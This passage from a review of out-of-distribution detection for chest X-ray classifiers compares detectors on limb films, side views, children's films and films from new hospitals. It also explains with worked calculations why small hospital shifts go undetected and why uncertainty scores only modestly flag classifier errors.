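Some studies test their detectors only on the wrong kind of image. The system in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* calculates four scores and flags an image if any of them passes its limit. Trained on chest X-rays from Hanoi, it flagged all 400 limb X-rays in the test. In one example, the classifier reported "no finding" on an X-ray of a foot. Three of the scores passed their limits, but the fourth, entropy, did not. The researchers also measured the classifier's accuracy on chest X-rays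 from Stanford, but they tested the detector only on limb X-rays.

### Side views and children's films

A side view is closer to an ordinary film, since it shows the right part of the body. Karimi and colleagues took both their frontal and their side views from the Boston collection, so the hospital stayed the same. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial images and a second network tries to tell them from real ones, until the generator learned to imitate frontal films. To check a new film, they adjusted the generator's input step by step until its output was close enough to the film. They then compared the two images with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and flagged the film if the difference was statistically significant.

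At the best setting, this method caught 95% of side views and raised no false alarms, for an accuracy of 97.5%. When Karimi and colleagues instead treated frontal films as the unfamiliar ones, accuracy was 92.5%. Accuracy on side views ranged from 82.5% to 97.5% depending on how closely the generated image had to match, and choosing the best setting requires some side views to test it on. A simple edge-detection program reached 83%, so the outlines alone show much of the difference between the views.

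Children's films differ more subtly from adult ones. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, took their alarm rule from industrial quality control. They trained a network to tell normal NIH films from abnormal ones, then averaged the features of the familiar films to get a reference. A new film's score is the cosine similarity between its features and that reference, which is 1 if the two lists of features point in the same direction. They flag any film whose score is more than three standard deviations from the training films' average.

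The detector caught 98.4% of images that weren't chest X-rays, such as CT scans and bone X-rays, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. It caught 85.4% of children's chest X-rays, with a false-alarm rate of 14.9%. Another method, which trains a network to pack familiar images into as small a region as possible, caught 68.5% of the children's X-rays and raised slightly more false alarms.

The jump in false alarms is odd because the familiar films came from NIH in both tests, and a detector with fixed limits should flag about the same share of them whatever the unfamiliar images are. If the scores were normally distributed, limits of three standard deviations would flag only 0.3% of them. The network, the limits or the choice of familiar films must have differed between the tests. The extra false alarms also make the gap in detection between the tests larger than it looks, because the detector missed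 more of the children's films despite flagging far more of the familiar ones.

It is also uncertain how much of the result is due to age. The children's films come from a separate collection, as in Di Salvo and colleagues' test, and Zamzmi and colleagues warn that the hospital or imaging technique could be responsible instead. They also point out that the patients range from infants to 18-year-olds, and that some of the films look very much like adults' films.

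### Three kinds of outlier in one benchmark

Cao and colleagues compared degrees of unfamiliarity in one study by defining three "use-cases" according to what is wrong with the image. For chest X-rays, they tested these on two classifiers, one trained on NIH frontal films and the other on side views from Alicante.

| Use-case | What is wrong | Unfamiliar images for the NIH frontal classifier | Unfamiliar images for the Alicante side-view classifier |
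|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated to the task | Photographs, handwritten digits, random noise, limb X-rays | The same |
| 2 | Incorrectly prepared | Alicante side views, AP films, AP films taken lying down, children's films | Alicante PA films, AP films, AP films taken lying down, children's films |
| 3 | Shows a disease missing from the training data | NIH films with cardiomegaly, a nodule, a mass or pneumothorax | Alicante films with the same four findings |

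Cao and colleagues tuned every detector, like their binary classifier, on some groups of unfamiliar images and tested it on the others, repeating the random draw several times. Tuning this way still gives a detector more help than a hospital could offer if it had no examples of the fault. Each test set had equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

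The detectors worked on raw pixels, on the classifier's outputs and features, or on a separate network such as an autoencoder. The Mahalanobis distance and the binary classifier were among the best detectors on average across all the tests, which also included retinal photographs and lymph node slides. The three best detectors that used only the classifier were more accurate than any that needed a separate network, except on the retinal photographs. The gap between the four leading methods closed quickly as Cao and colleagues added more kinds of outlier for tuning, so collecting varied examples may matter as much as the choice of method.

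On chest X-rays, many of the detectors performed adequately in use-cases 1 and 2. In use-case 3, none was significantly more accurate than guessing across the repeated trials, on either frontal or side views.

A badly placed threshold could explain at most part of this failure. The detector learned its threshold from one disease and applied it to three others, so its accuracy could be poor even if its scores were informative. But when Cao and colleagues plotted the features from an autoencoder, films with unseen diseases were thoroughly mixed with the familiar ones, so no threshold on distance would have separated the two groups. Wrong views and wrong body parts did lie apart from the familiar films.

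ODIN was among the detectors that failed here, although it worked reasonably well on unseen findings in a later test by Berger and colleagues. One likely reason is that their classifiers only had to separate two categories, whereas the NIH classifier had to recognise ten findings that often occur together.

### When the view and the hospital change together

In use-case 2 with the NIH classifier, all the wrongly prepared films came from Alicante, so the view or age group, the country, the scanner and the file preparation all changed at once. A detector that reacted only to the hospital would have scored perfectly, so the detectors that appear to recognise a wrongly prepared film may not be doing so.

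Cao and colleagues describe the familiar NIH films simply as frontal, and many NIH films are AP, so an AP film should not be new to this classifier. If a detector flagged the AP films from Alicante, it was probably responding to something else about them, and so detecting a new hospital. The published averages can't show whether this happened, because they combine these films with the side views and the children's films.

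The test with Alicante side views avoids this problem because the familiar and unfamiliar films come from the same hospital. Many detectors still worked, so they can evidently recognise a change between side and frontal views without a change of hospital. Karimi and colleagues' results in Boston support this. Use-case 3 and the pacemaker test by Anthony and Kamnitsas also each stay within one dataset, so neither can show whether a detector would recognise a new hospital.

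The reverse confusion is just as easy, because a difference in view can pass for a difference in hospital. In Chapagai and colleagues' test sets, the share of AP films was 38.4% for NIH, 83.7% for Stanford and zero for Hanoi. Imagine a detector that can do nothing except recognise AP films, and flags them all. For a yes-or-no detector, the AUROC is the average of the share of unfamiliar films flagged and the share of familiar films accepted:

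- Stanford against NIH: (0.837 + 0.616) / 2 = 0.73
- Hanoi against NIH: (0 + 0.616) / 2 = 0.31

The AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.31 come entirely from the mix of views and would not change if all three hospitals used the same scanner. A reader who thought they measured detection of a new hospital would mistake 0.73 for moderate success and 0.31 for a strange failure.

Differences in patients, such as the older age of Stanford's patients, could have a similar effect. Comparing only films with the same finding would not fully solve this, because the collections also use different labelling methods, as *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* notes. The same label may therefore not describe the same group of patients.

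Woodland, Altaie and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, used a test in which detecting a new source gave no advantage. They trained a GAN on NIH films and tested it on 2,036 films from another repository, the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center. They counted 1,000 ordinary frontal films from that repository as familiar. The others had something wrong with them, such as inverted greys, ribs removed by software or most of a lung missing. Each film's score was the error between it and the closest copy the GAN could produce. A detector that responded only to the new source would give high scores to both groups and so fail to separate them.

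The mean AUROC was 0.82, well below the best results for other body parts, even though many of these faults are obvious at a glance. This design suits a hospital that wants to find faulty films from a new source. It cannot measure how easily a detector can tell the new source from the old one, because it treats ordinary films from both as normal.

### What a clean test needs

A clean test of whether a detector flags images from a new hospital would change the hospital and as little else as possible. It would use adult PA films from both places, with the same mix of ages, sexes and findings, and convert all the files the same way. Rafferty and Rajan took one of these steps by keeping only PA films. Findings are harder to match, and ideally the same radiologists would read both sets.

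The detector should also have no access to the new hospital's films before the test. Its threshold would come from held-out films from the training hospital, and its false-alarm rate from a second held-out set from the same hospital. Several new hospitals would be better than one, because a detector can respond to a peculiarity of a single archive, such as a burned-in marker or an unusual grey scale.

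To isolate the effect of the scanner, one would need films from different machines at the same hospital. The matched films from two makes of scanner that Stammel and colleagues used to test classifiers would be suitable for testing a detector. Karimi and colleagues mention AdverX-Ray, a detector designed for differences in hardware, which examines small patches of a film for artefacts. They report that it performs poorly on films from devices that are new to it.

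Matching has the drawback of removing real differences between hospitals. If the new site has older patients and more bedside films, an alarm triggered by those differences is not a mistake. An unmatched test therefore better shows how often the detector would raise an alarm in practice, while a matched test is needed to find out what triggered the alarm.

### Ordinary films from another hospital

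The studies closest to such a test are by Zamzmi and colleagues and by Guo, Gichoya and colleagues (*MedShift*, 2021). Both groups trained detectors on chest films from one source and ran them on films from others. Neither group describes matching the films for view or age.

| Study | Detector | Trained on → tested on | Detection AUROC | False-alarm rate | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
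| Zamzmi and colleagues | Cosine similarity of features | NIH → Alicante | Not reported; about 0.92 by the estimate below | 17.4% | Flagged 85.2% of Alicante films |
| Guo and colleagues | Autoencoder, one detector per finding | Emory → Stanford | Not reported | Not reported | Scores partly overlap with Emory's |
| Guo and colleagues | Autoencoder, one detector per finding | Emory → Boston | Not reported | Not reported | Less overlap than Stanford for consolidation |

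So only one of the three comparisons has a false-alarm rate, and none has a published AUROC. That is very little evidence, given how many detectors researchers have tested on images of knees and hands and on photographs.

If both hospitals' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the missing AUROC for Alicante would be about 0.92, given a detection rate of 85.2% and a false-alarm rate of 17.4%. But that false-alarm rate would mean about 35 false alarms a day in a department that takes 200 films. On the same assumption, a stricter threshold that flagged 5% of familiar films would catch about 63% of the Alicante films. At the 0.9% rate from the test with non-chest images, the detector would catch only about 35% of the Alicante films, compared with 98.4% of the non-chest images.

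The 85.2% may also include some easier cases. Zamzmi and colleagues describe the whole Alicante collection of 160,000 images and don't mention removing side views. About a third of the collection is something other than usable frontal films. If the test had the same proportion and the detector flagged all of those images, it flagged about 78% of the frontal films. Children's films in the collection could have raised the figure further.

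A high detection rate would also be a drawback, because a detector that flags 85% of films at a new hospital can't help anyone decide which patients need a second look. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, distinguish between outliers and drift for this reason. An outlier is a single odd film, such as a knee film, that the classifier shouldn't be trusted with, though it may still work well on the rest. Drift affects the data as a whole, and the response is to re-evaluate, retrain or withdraw the classifier. A new hospital is much more like drift. *CheXstray* (2022) describes a system for monitoring drift, tested on the Stanford and Alicante collections. The Alicante collection preserves the order in which patients had their films taken.

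### MedShift

Guo and colleagues wanted to help hospitals clean up datasets without exchanging patients' films. They trained a separate detector for each of 14 labels, using 199,029 chest films from Emory University in Georgia. Each detector has an autoencoder trained to rebuild Emory films and a second network trained to distinguish real films from rebuilt ones. A film's score is the reconstruction error plus the second network's estimate that the film is abnormal. Emory can then send the trained detectors to another hospital, which runs them on its own films.

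In its present form, this system needs labels, because it sends each film to the detector for that film's finding. A film with consolidation, for example, must be labelled as such before it can go to the consolidation detector. The advantage is that the comparison is partly matched, since Emory's consolidation films are compared with Stanford's and Boston's.

Guo and colleagues plotted the scores but didn't calculate how well the scores separated the hospitals. They divided each finding's films into five groups by score, removed the strangest groups one at a time, and tested an Emory-trained classifier on the remaining films after each removal. If the detector had found the films responsible for poor transfer, removing them should have improved the results.

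| Films from outside Emory | AUROC on all films | AUROC on the least strange group | AUROC on Emory's own test films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford chest films, 14 labels pooled | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.710 |
| Boston chest films, 14 labels pooled | 0.731 | 0.747 | 0.710 |
| Stanford bone X-rays, average over seven body parts | 0.902 | 0.969 | 0.984 |

Removing the strangest images worked well on the bone X-rays, where the classifier named the body part. On chest films, Guo and colleagues had to discard nearly four-fifths of the Stanford films to raise the AUROC by 0.015. That gain also depends on the averaging method. When each chest label counted equally, the Stanford AUROC was 0.640 after they removed the strangest group and 0.634 when only the least strange group was left. With another detector, f-AnoGAN, the pooled AUROC for Boston fell from 0.731 to 0.712 as they removed the strange films.

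There was also no clear loss of performance to recover, since the classifier's pooled AUROC was lower at Emory than at either of the other hospitals. That comparison is shaky, however, because the AUROCs seem to depend on the operating thresholds. They match the average of sensitivity and specificity, which suggests that Guo and colleagues calculated them from yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities. At Emory the classifier recognised only 11% of the support devices, by far the most common label in the test set, and this alone lowers the pooled figure considerably. Guo and colleagues conclude that removing shifted films brings performance close to the internal level, but also describe shifted chest films as relatively difficult to identify. The results for bone X-rays support their conclusion, but those for chest films don't.

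### Where the results disagree

Zamzmi and colleagues' detector separated images from two hospitals fairly well, but Guo and colleagues found a partial overlap that varied with the hospital. The studies used different hospitals and detectors, which could explain the different results. The NIH and Alicante images may look less alike than those from Emory and Stanford because of the scanners or how each archive prepared its files.

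Guo and colleagues found that Boston's consolidation films stand out more than Stanford's, which fits other evidence. Rafferty and Rajan's network, trained to identify which dataset a film came from, also recognised Boston's films more reliably than Stanford's. Although the network had learned from examples of every hospital, its success shows that most films contain enough information to identify their source. When a detector misses a film from a new hospital, the cause is therefore more likely to be the detector than a lack of visible differences.

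The type of detector probably matters too. Karimi and colleagues quote earlier AUROCs of 0.529 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.467 for ODIN and 0.805 for nearest neighbours on collections of COVID-19 films. Such films may differ from the training data in both hospital and disease, so these figures don't separate the two effects. As in the tests on limb X-rays, though, feature distances did much better than confidence scores. These studies don't establish whether that advantage holds when the view, the patients and the file preparation are all the same. The public collections contain enough adult PA films to test this by running both kinds of detector on matched films from three or four hospitals.

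## Why do small shifts go undetected?

Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to identify the hospital a chest film came from is almost always right, yet a detector built without films from the new hospital may miss the change. The network learns from labelled films which combination of features separates the hospitals. The detector can't learn this combination from one hospital's films, so it has to count a departure from the average in any direction. Films also vary in many ways unrelated to the hospital, and this variation can hide a small shift.

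### Known and unknown directions

Suppose, as an idealised case, that a film has d independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 at the training hospital. At the new hospital, the mean is shifted by 3 standard deviations in one direction and nothing else changes. We can always rotate the axes so that this direction is the first feature, f₁.

A classifier that has learned the direction can use f₁ alone as its score. The difference between a random new film's score and a random familiar film's score then has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, so

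AUROC = Φ(3/√2) = 0.98

The Mahalanobis detector has no such direction to use, so it adds up every squared feature:

score = f₁² + f₂² + … + f_d²

At the training hospital, each squared feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the score has a mean of d and a variance of 2d. At the new hospital, f₁ is 3 + z, where z is a standard normal variable. Therefore f₁² is 9 + 6z + z², which has a mean of 10 and a variance of 38. This gives the score a mean of d + 9 and a variance of 2d + 36. The shift adds 9 to the score's mean regardless of the number of features, while the variance grows with d.

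DenseNet-121 has 1,024 features in its last layer. With that many, familiar scores have a standard deviation of √2048, or about 45, and an extra 9 hardly shows. The difference between a new score and a familiar one has a variance of 4d + 36 = 4,132, so

AUROC ≈ Φ(9/√4132) = Φ(0.14) = 0.56

The normal approximation is poor with two features, but the AUROC has an exact formula. A familiar film scores above x with probability exp(−x/2). Averaging this over the new hospital's scores gives a probability of ½ · exp(−9/4) ≈ 0.05 that a familiar film scores higher than a film from the new hospital, so the AUROC is 0.95.

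| Number of features | Detection AUROC, Mahalanobis | New films flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.67 | 16% |
| 1,024 | 0.56 | 7% |

With the direction known, the figures would be 0.98 and 91% in every row.

The shift between public collections may be larger than three standard deviations. A classifier would need a shift of about 6.2 standard deviations to tell two hospitals apart with 99.9% accuracy. Even with a shift that large, the Mahalanobis detector would reach an AUROC of only 0.72 with 1,024 features, and it would need a shift of about 10.5 standard deviations to reach 0.95. Correlations between features don't change these results, as long as the shift is measured after the Mahalanobis distance has rescaled the features.

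The result depends much more on the assumption that only the mean changes. If the new hospital's features also had 10% more variance in every direction, the AUROC would rise from 0.56 to 0.95. With 10% less variance, it would fall to 0.06, and the new films would look more typical than the training films. Real features also aren't normally distributed. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) identifies the length of the feature vector as a strong confounder that makes the distance a worse detector. So 0.56 doesn't predict the AUROC for any particular pair of hospitals, and the detector that Zamzmi and colleagues moved from NIH to Alicante evidently did far better. The calculation does explain how a detector can fail on a shift that another network detects easily.

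### A fix that may remove the signal

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in real features in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They trained a network on photographs from 100 categories and tested the detector on photographs from ten others. The unfamiliar photographs lay further out only in the 120 directions with the most variance. The remaining directions contributed enough to the total distance to limit the AUROC to 0.75. In a simulation where the groups differed in only one feature, the AUROC was 0.83.

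The proposed fix, the relative Mahalanobis distance, takes the usual Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training data, ignoring class. The two distances are nearly equal in directions that don't distinguish the classes, so those directions mostly cancel. This raised the AUROC to 0.81 on the photographs and to 1.00 in the simulation.

Subtracting the distances could easily make a new hospital harder to detect. If the shift lies in a direction unrelated to disease, it adds 9 to both distances, and the subtraction removes it along with the noise. Anthony and Kamnitsas's results for rulers and annotations on skin photographs and ultrasound images fit this prediction. The relative distance had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.20 lower than the ordinary distance in all four comparisons.

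### Does training for disease discard the scanner's traces?

Another explanation is that training a classifier to recognize disease removes traces of the hospital and scanner from its features, so the detector never receives them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes two ways a feature-based detector can fail. The features of familiar and unfamiliar images may be indistinguishable, or irrelevant features may obscure the useful ones. If training had removed the traces, the features would be indistinguishable, and no method of measuring distance could tell the images apart.

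Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, provide good evidence against this for chest X-rays. They trained DenseNet-121 networks to recognise one label at a time, using films from one or two of the Boston, Stanford, NIH and Alicante collections. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's last-layer features to predict the hospital. It was almost always right, even for hospitals the network hadn't been trained on. The same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease the network was trained to recognise. They fitted separate classifiers for films with and without the disease, so differences in disease frequency can't explain the result. Networks trained on atelectasis retained the least information about the hospital, but the classifier still identified it from their features 93% of the time, compared with 99% for the other networks.

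So the traces survive training, but training may weaken them. In the pacemaker test by Anthony and Kamnitsas, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.571 at ResNet18's last hidden layer and 0.751 at the best layer. Both layers have 512 features, so the number of features can't explain the gap. Under the idealised calculation, these AUROCs correspond to shifts of about 2.9 and 5.6 standard deviations. The pacemaker's effect would then be about half as large at the last layer, but a classifier trained on labelled examples could still detect it well.

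### A direct test in fetal ultrasound

If the training task determines what a detector can pick up, changing the task should change the result. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on fetal ultrasound images, not chest X-rays. They trained ResNet-50 networks on one private collection for four tasks: identifying the body part shown (the task of clinical interest), the scanner model (one of three), the image file type, or the mother's weight group. For each task they tried eight ways of scoring uncertainty and five random seeds, which made 160 networks in total.

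Two sets of unfamiliar images showed the same four body parts, but one came from another site with advanced scanners and the other from African clinics with simpler machines. With almost every score, the networks trained to recognise scanners detected both sets significantly better than networks trained on any other task, including recognising body parts.

The ranking changed when the anatomy was unfamiliar. The body-part networks did best by a wide margin on other fetal views from the training collection. The scanner networks were slightly ahead again on other fetal views from the second site, perhaps because some of those images came from different probes or settings.

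This is fairly strong evidence that the training task matters, but weaker evidence that training for a diagnosis removes scanner traces from the features. Only two of the eight scores measure how densely the training images surround a new image in feature space. The others use the network's predictions, which depend on the scanner when the network is trained to identify scanners. The result also doesn't conflict with Compton and colleagues, because a scanner trace can be strong enough for a linear classifier to find and still make up too little of the total variation to affect a distance. Training the network to identify scanners would make that trace larger.

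Wong and colleagues also used the scores to choose which images the body-part classifier should skip. The scanner networks' scores were worse for this than the classifier's own scores, although they were better for detecting the unfamiliar sources.

### Do resizing and normalisation erase the difference?

Classifiers usually receive X-rays that have been shrunk and had their grey levels standardised, which removes some differences between scanners. For example, if one scanner's pixel values equal another's multiplied by a positive constant, plus an offset, subtracting each image's mean and dividing by its standard deviation makes the two images identical. A detector that runs after this step can't pick up such a difference, but the difference can't affect the classifier's output either.

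Standardising the images leaves most of the differences between the public collections intact. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 frontal films from each of the same four collections, resized them and saved them with the same compression. They cropped each film to the lungs, blacked out the top corners, where markers usually appear, and normalised its grey levels. The table gives the average F1 scores of a ResNet-50 trained to identify which collection a film came from. Guessing would give about 25%.

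| What remained of the film | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Film cropped to the lungs | 99.3% |
| Heart and lung tissue only | 99.0% |
| Outlines of the organs | 88.6% |
| Filled shapes of the organs | 86.6% |

The outlines contain no grey levels, so a network that identifies the collection from them must be using the patients' build and position, or quirks in how the outlining program handled each collection. Some of the 99.3% may therefore have little to do with scanners.

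Compton and colleagues kept only the central 8 × 8 pixels of each film, which leaves hardly any anatomy. A network still distinguished Boston and Stanford films from NIH and Alicante films 99.6% of the time, and identified the exact collection 73% of the time. The researchers didn't normalise each film separately, so overall brightness may have helped. Such a strong signal in 64 pixels most likely comes from the way each archive prepared its files.

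A live feed from another hospital might not contain this signal. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation by using films pooled from many US sites. Linear classifiers using the features of 18 public networks identified which of 15 manufacturers made the scanner for 86% of films, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common one. They identified which of 37 institutions a film came from 47% of the time, compared with 20% for the same kind of guess. Choosing among 37 options is harder than choosing among four, and there were fewer films to train on, but ordinary hospitals may also differ much less than the famous archives do.

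There is also some evidence that the differences left after resizing affect accuracy. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, measured how much of each film's signal lies in coarse structure and how much in fine detail. They grouped films by the shape of this profile, ignoring overall signal strength. A Stanford-trained classifier's AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and label mix, sometimes nearly twice as much. The films in this test came from all four collections, so the groups may partly reflect which collection each film came from, but performance also varied between groups within single collections.

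### Is one hospital already too varied?

A training hospital's films vary because it X-rays patients standing and at the bedside, uses several machines, and sees people with and without pacemakers. If those films vary widely in the same direction as the new hospital's shift, the new films won't stand out. Suppose this variety triples the standard deviation in that direction. A shift that would have been 3 standard deviations is then only 1, and it adds only 1 to the squared distance. With 1,024 features, the Mahalanobis AUROC would be 0.51.

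But a classifier given the direction of the shift would also do worse, falling from 0.98 to 0.76. Since networks can identify the hospital almost perfectly, this can't be the whole explanation, at least for the public archives. The hospitals must hardly overlap in some combination of features.

Some kinds of change are harder to detect than others. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on Stanford films, then added a small dark or bright square to the test films. The heart looks bright on X-rays, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was about 6% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. When they retrained the networks on films with artificially darkened hearts, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones.

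Evidence on a possible cause comes from skin photographs, where the unfamiliar images had ink marks in various colours. The feature directions that best separated ink similar in colour to the skin lesions from other ink tended to have more variance in the training data (a rank correlation of 0.47), and the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to high-variance directions. Across the real skin images, feature-based detectors had an average AUROC 7.1 percentage points lower for marks of a dissimilar colour than for marks of a similar colour, while the difference for confidence scores was only 1.5 points. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors, but finding these directions required examples of the marks.

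A nearest-neighbour detector has a related problem because it doesn't rescale the features by their variance. If the difference between standing and bedside films is the largest source of variation, it will dominate the detector's distances. Even without a dominant source, distances between films become hard to tell apart when there are many features. In the idealised setting with 1,024 features, the squared distance between two random familiar films averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of only 91. This may partly explain why a film's nearest neighbours vary so much between networks. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained networks on the same chest films and disease labels, changing only the random seed, and found that two such networks shared only 6% to 10% of a film's ten nearest neighbours. The distance to those neighbours, which the detector uses, may vary less between networks than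 the neighbours themselves.

### Confidence from a misleading cue

Confidence scores can also fail because a classifier that uses the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis may become more confident on a film from elsewhere. Suppose it has fully learned how common pneumonia is at each of Zech and colleagues' two hospitals, and the lungs on a film from a third hospital show no evidence either way. The classifier would report a 34% chance of pneumonia if the film happened to resemble Mount Sinai's, and 1.2% if it resembled NIH's. The second result would count as a confident negative.

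Compton and colleagues found signs that classifiers learn such cues. They measured accuracy separately for films with and without a disease at each of two hospitals, and took the lowest of the four figures. Adding the second hospital's films to the training data lowered this figure in 47 of 108 comparisons. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for films whose label could be guessed correctly from the hospital and fell for the others.

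The effect on detectors is less well documented. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that detection became much worse as the correlation between a misleading cue and the label increased in training, but they worked outside medicine. Testing this in chest X-rays would require training classifiers on hospitals with equal and unequal disease rates, then comparing their confidence scores on films from a third hospital. The cue also can't explain why a feature distance misses a shift, since a film can lie far from the training films and still get a confident answer.

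### Predictions, remedies and costs

The explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions and call for different remedies.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant directions drown out the shift | A linear classifier separates hospitals that a distance does not | Example films from other hospitals | The next hospital may differ in another way |
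| Disease training weakens the traces | Earlier layers and scanner-trained networks detect more | Several layers, or scanner-aware training | More false alarms, or a second network to maintain |
| Preparation removes the traces | No network can name the hospital afterwards | Run the detector on the original files | Alarms about differences the classifier never receives |
| The training hospital is too varied | Detection improves when comparing films of the same view | A separate reference for each view | Fewer films for each reference |
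| A hospital cue keeps confidence high | Confidence fails where feature distance works | Equal disease rates across training hospitals | Discarded training films |

The evidence for chest X-rays is strongest for the first row and weakest for the third. Example outliers address the first directly by supplying a direction, which needn't be exact. If the learned direction is 60 degrees away from the true one, a shift of 3 standard deviations still gives an AUROC of 0.86. At 80 degrees the AUROC is 0.64, still better than the Mahalanobis detector's 0.56. At 90 degrees the detector performs at chance, and two random directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. The usefulness of example outliers therefore depends on whether hospitals tend to differ in similar ways. Compton and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier for each set of hospitals, so their results don't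 establish whether they do. Training a detector to separate Boston from Stanford and testing it on Alicante would be more informative.

Using several layers helps when the traces of a shift are stronger earlier in the network, but separate detectors accumulate false alarms, and summing the layers into one score adds noise from irrelevant directions. With four layers of 1,024 independent features and a shift of 3 in only one layer, the idealised AUROC falls from 0.56 for that layer alone to 0.53 for the sum.

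Scanner-aware training needs a record of which machine took each film. It also produces a detector that is good at identifying new machines, but the ultrasound results suggest that this is a poor way to predict which images the classifier will get wrong. Equalising disease rates takes less effort but means leaving out films. In the 47 cases where adding a second hospital's data had made the classifier worse, equalising improved on the unbalanced mixture 45 times, but only 33 of those classifiers beat one trained at a single hospital.

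A hospital that has the records for scanner-aware training may not need that training to detect a new machine. Anthony and colleagues note that the file's metadata can identify a new device or site. An image-based detector is more useful for changes that the metadata don't record, such as a mark on the film or an unannounced change in processing, and these changes may well be small.

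## Do the scores pick out the images the classifier gets wrong?

The scores are only modestly good at picking out the images the classifier gets wrong. In the most detailed test at new hospitals, by Chapagai and colleagues, the classifier's own confidence separated correct positive reports from false ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69. More complex scores haven't consistently improved on simple measures like this one. Unfamiliarity is an even weaker guide to errors, because a classifier can make fewer errors at a new hospital than at the one where it was trained.

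### An unfamiliar film is not necessarily a misread one

Chapagai and colleagues count each pairing of a film with a finding as one answer and mark it right or wrong against the film's label. The table shows how often their NIH-trained DenseNet-121 was wrong at each hospital. The NIH row covers half of the NIH test patients, because they used the other half to tune their error detectors.

| Hospital | Positive reports that were false | Negative answers that missed a finding | All answers that were wrong |
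|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 63.6% | 3.4% | 7.7% |
| Stanford | 47.1% | 11.3% | 14.3% |
| Hanoi | 56.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |

A perfect detector of new hospitals would flag every film from Stanford or Hanoi and none from NIH, giving it a detection AUROC of 1.0. If we used it to find the classifier's wrong answers, with half of the answers coming from NIH and half from the new hospital, its AUROC would be only 0.58 with Stanford and 0.43 with Hanoi. Chance is 0.5, so trusting the classifier more on NIH films than on Hanoi films would be worse than guessing.

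Label errors at NIH probably account for some of the difference between the hospitals. Hanoi's films also show fewer findings, so the classifier has fewer to miss. But a detector that responds to how a film looks can't account for either factor.

Networks that outline organs and tumours show the same pattern. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that accuracy usually dropped on images from a different source, but the networks still outlined some of those images well. They also failed on several familiar images, especially of kidney tumours and COVID-19.

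Some image properties help predict errors. One is the balance of coarse and fine detail, which Halimi and colleagues used to group chest films. But the groups with more errors are not necessarily the ones furthest from the training data.

### From a ranking to an AURC

An error detector ranks answers by confidence so that somebody can check the doubtful ones. Its error-detection AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Another common measure starts from the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of answers kept, starting with the most confident, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under this curve, the AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage:

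AURC = (1/n) Σ (wrong answers among the r most confident) / r, summed over r = 1 to n

Here are two invented classifiers, each with five films in order of confidence.

| Films kept | A's answer on the film added | A's error rate so far | B's answer on the film added | B's error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.50 | Right | 0 |
| 3 | Right | 0.33 | Wrong | 0.33 |
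| 4 | Right | 0.25 | Right | 0.25 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.40 | Right | 0.20 |
| **AURC** | | **0.30** | | **0.16** |

A's five error rates add up to 1.48, so its AURC, which is their average, is 0.30. If both of A's errors had been at the bottom of the ranking, its AURC would have been 0.13.

B has the lower AURC only because it makes one error and A makes two. B's confidence is no better than chance at finding its error, which lies exactly in the middle of the ranking, so its error-detection AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.67 for A. AURC therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its confidence score.

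The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a large number of films. If the classifier's overall error rate is e and its confidence carries no information, the risk is e at every coverage, so the AURC is also e. If confidence ranks every error below every correct answer, the risk is zero until coverage reaches 1 − e, and the AURC is

e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

So an AURC of 15% could come from a classifier that is wrong 15% of the time and has a useless score, or from one that is wrong half the time and has a perfect score. This makes AURC a sensible measure of a whole system, since a hospital cares about the errors that remain, but a poor way to compare scores across different classifiers.

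### Nine scores without a shift

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, avoided AURC for this reason. They compared nine scores, including the softmax probability of the predicted class, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, on six medical datasets without deliberately introducing a shift. One dataset consisted of 26,684 chest X-rays, on which the classifier had to recognise pneumonia.

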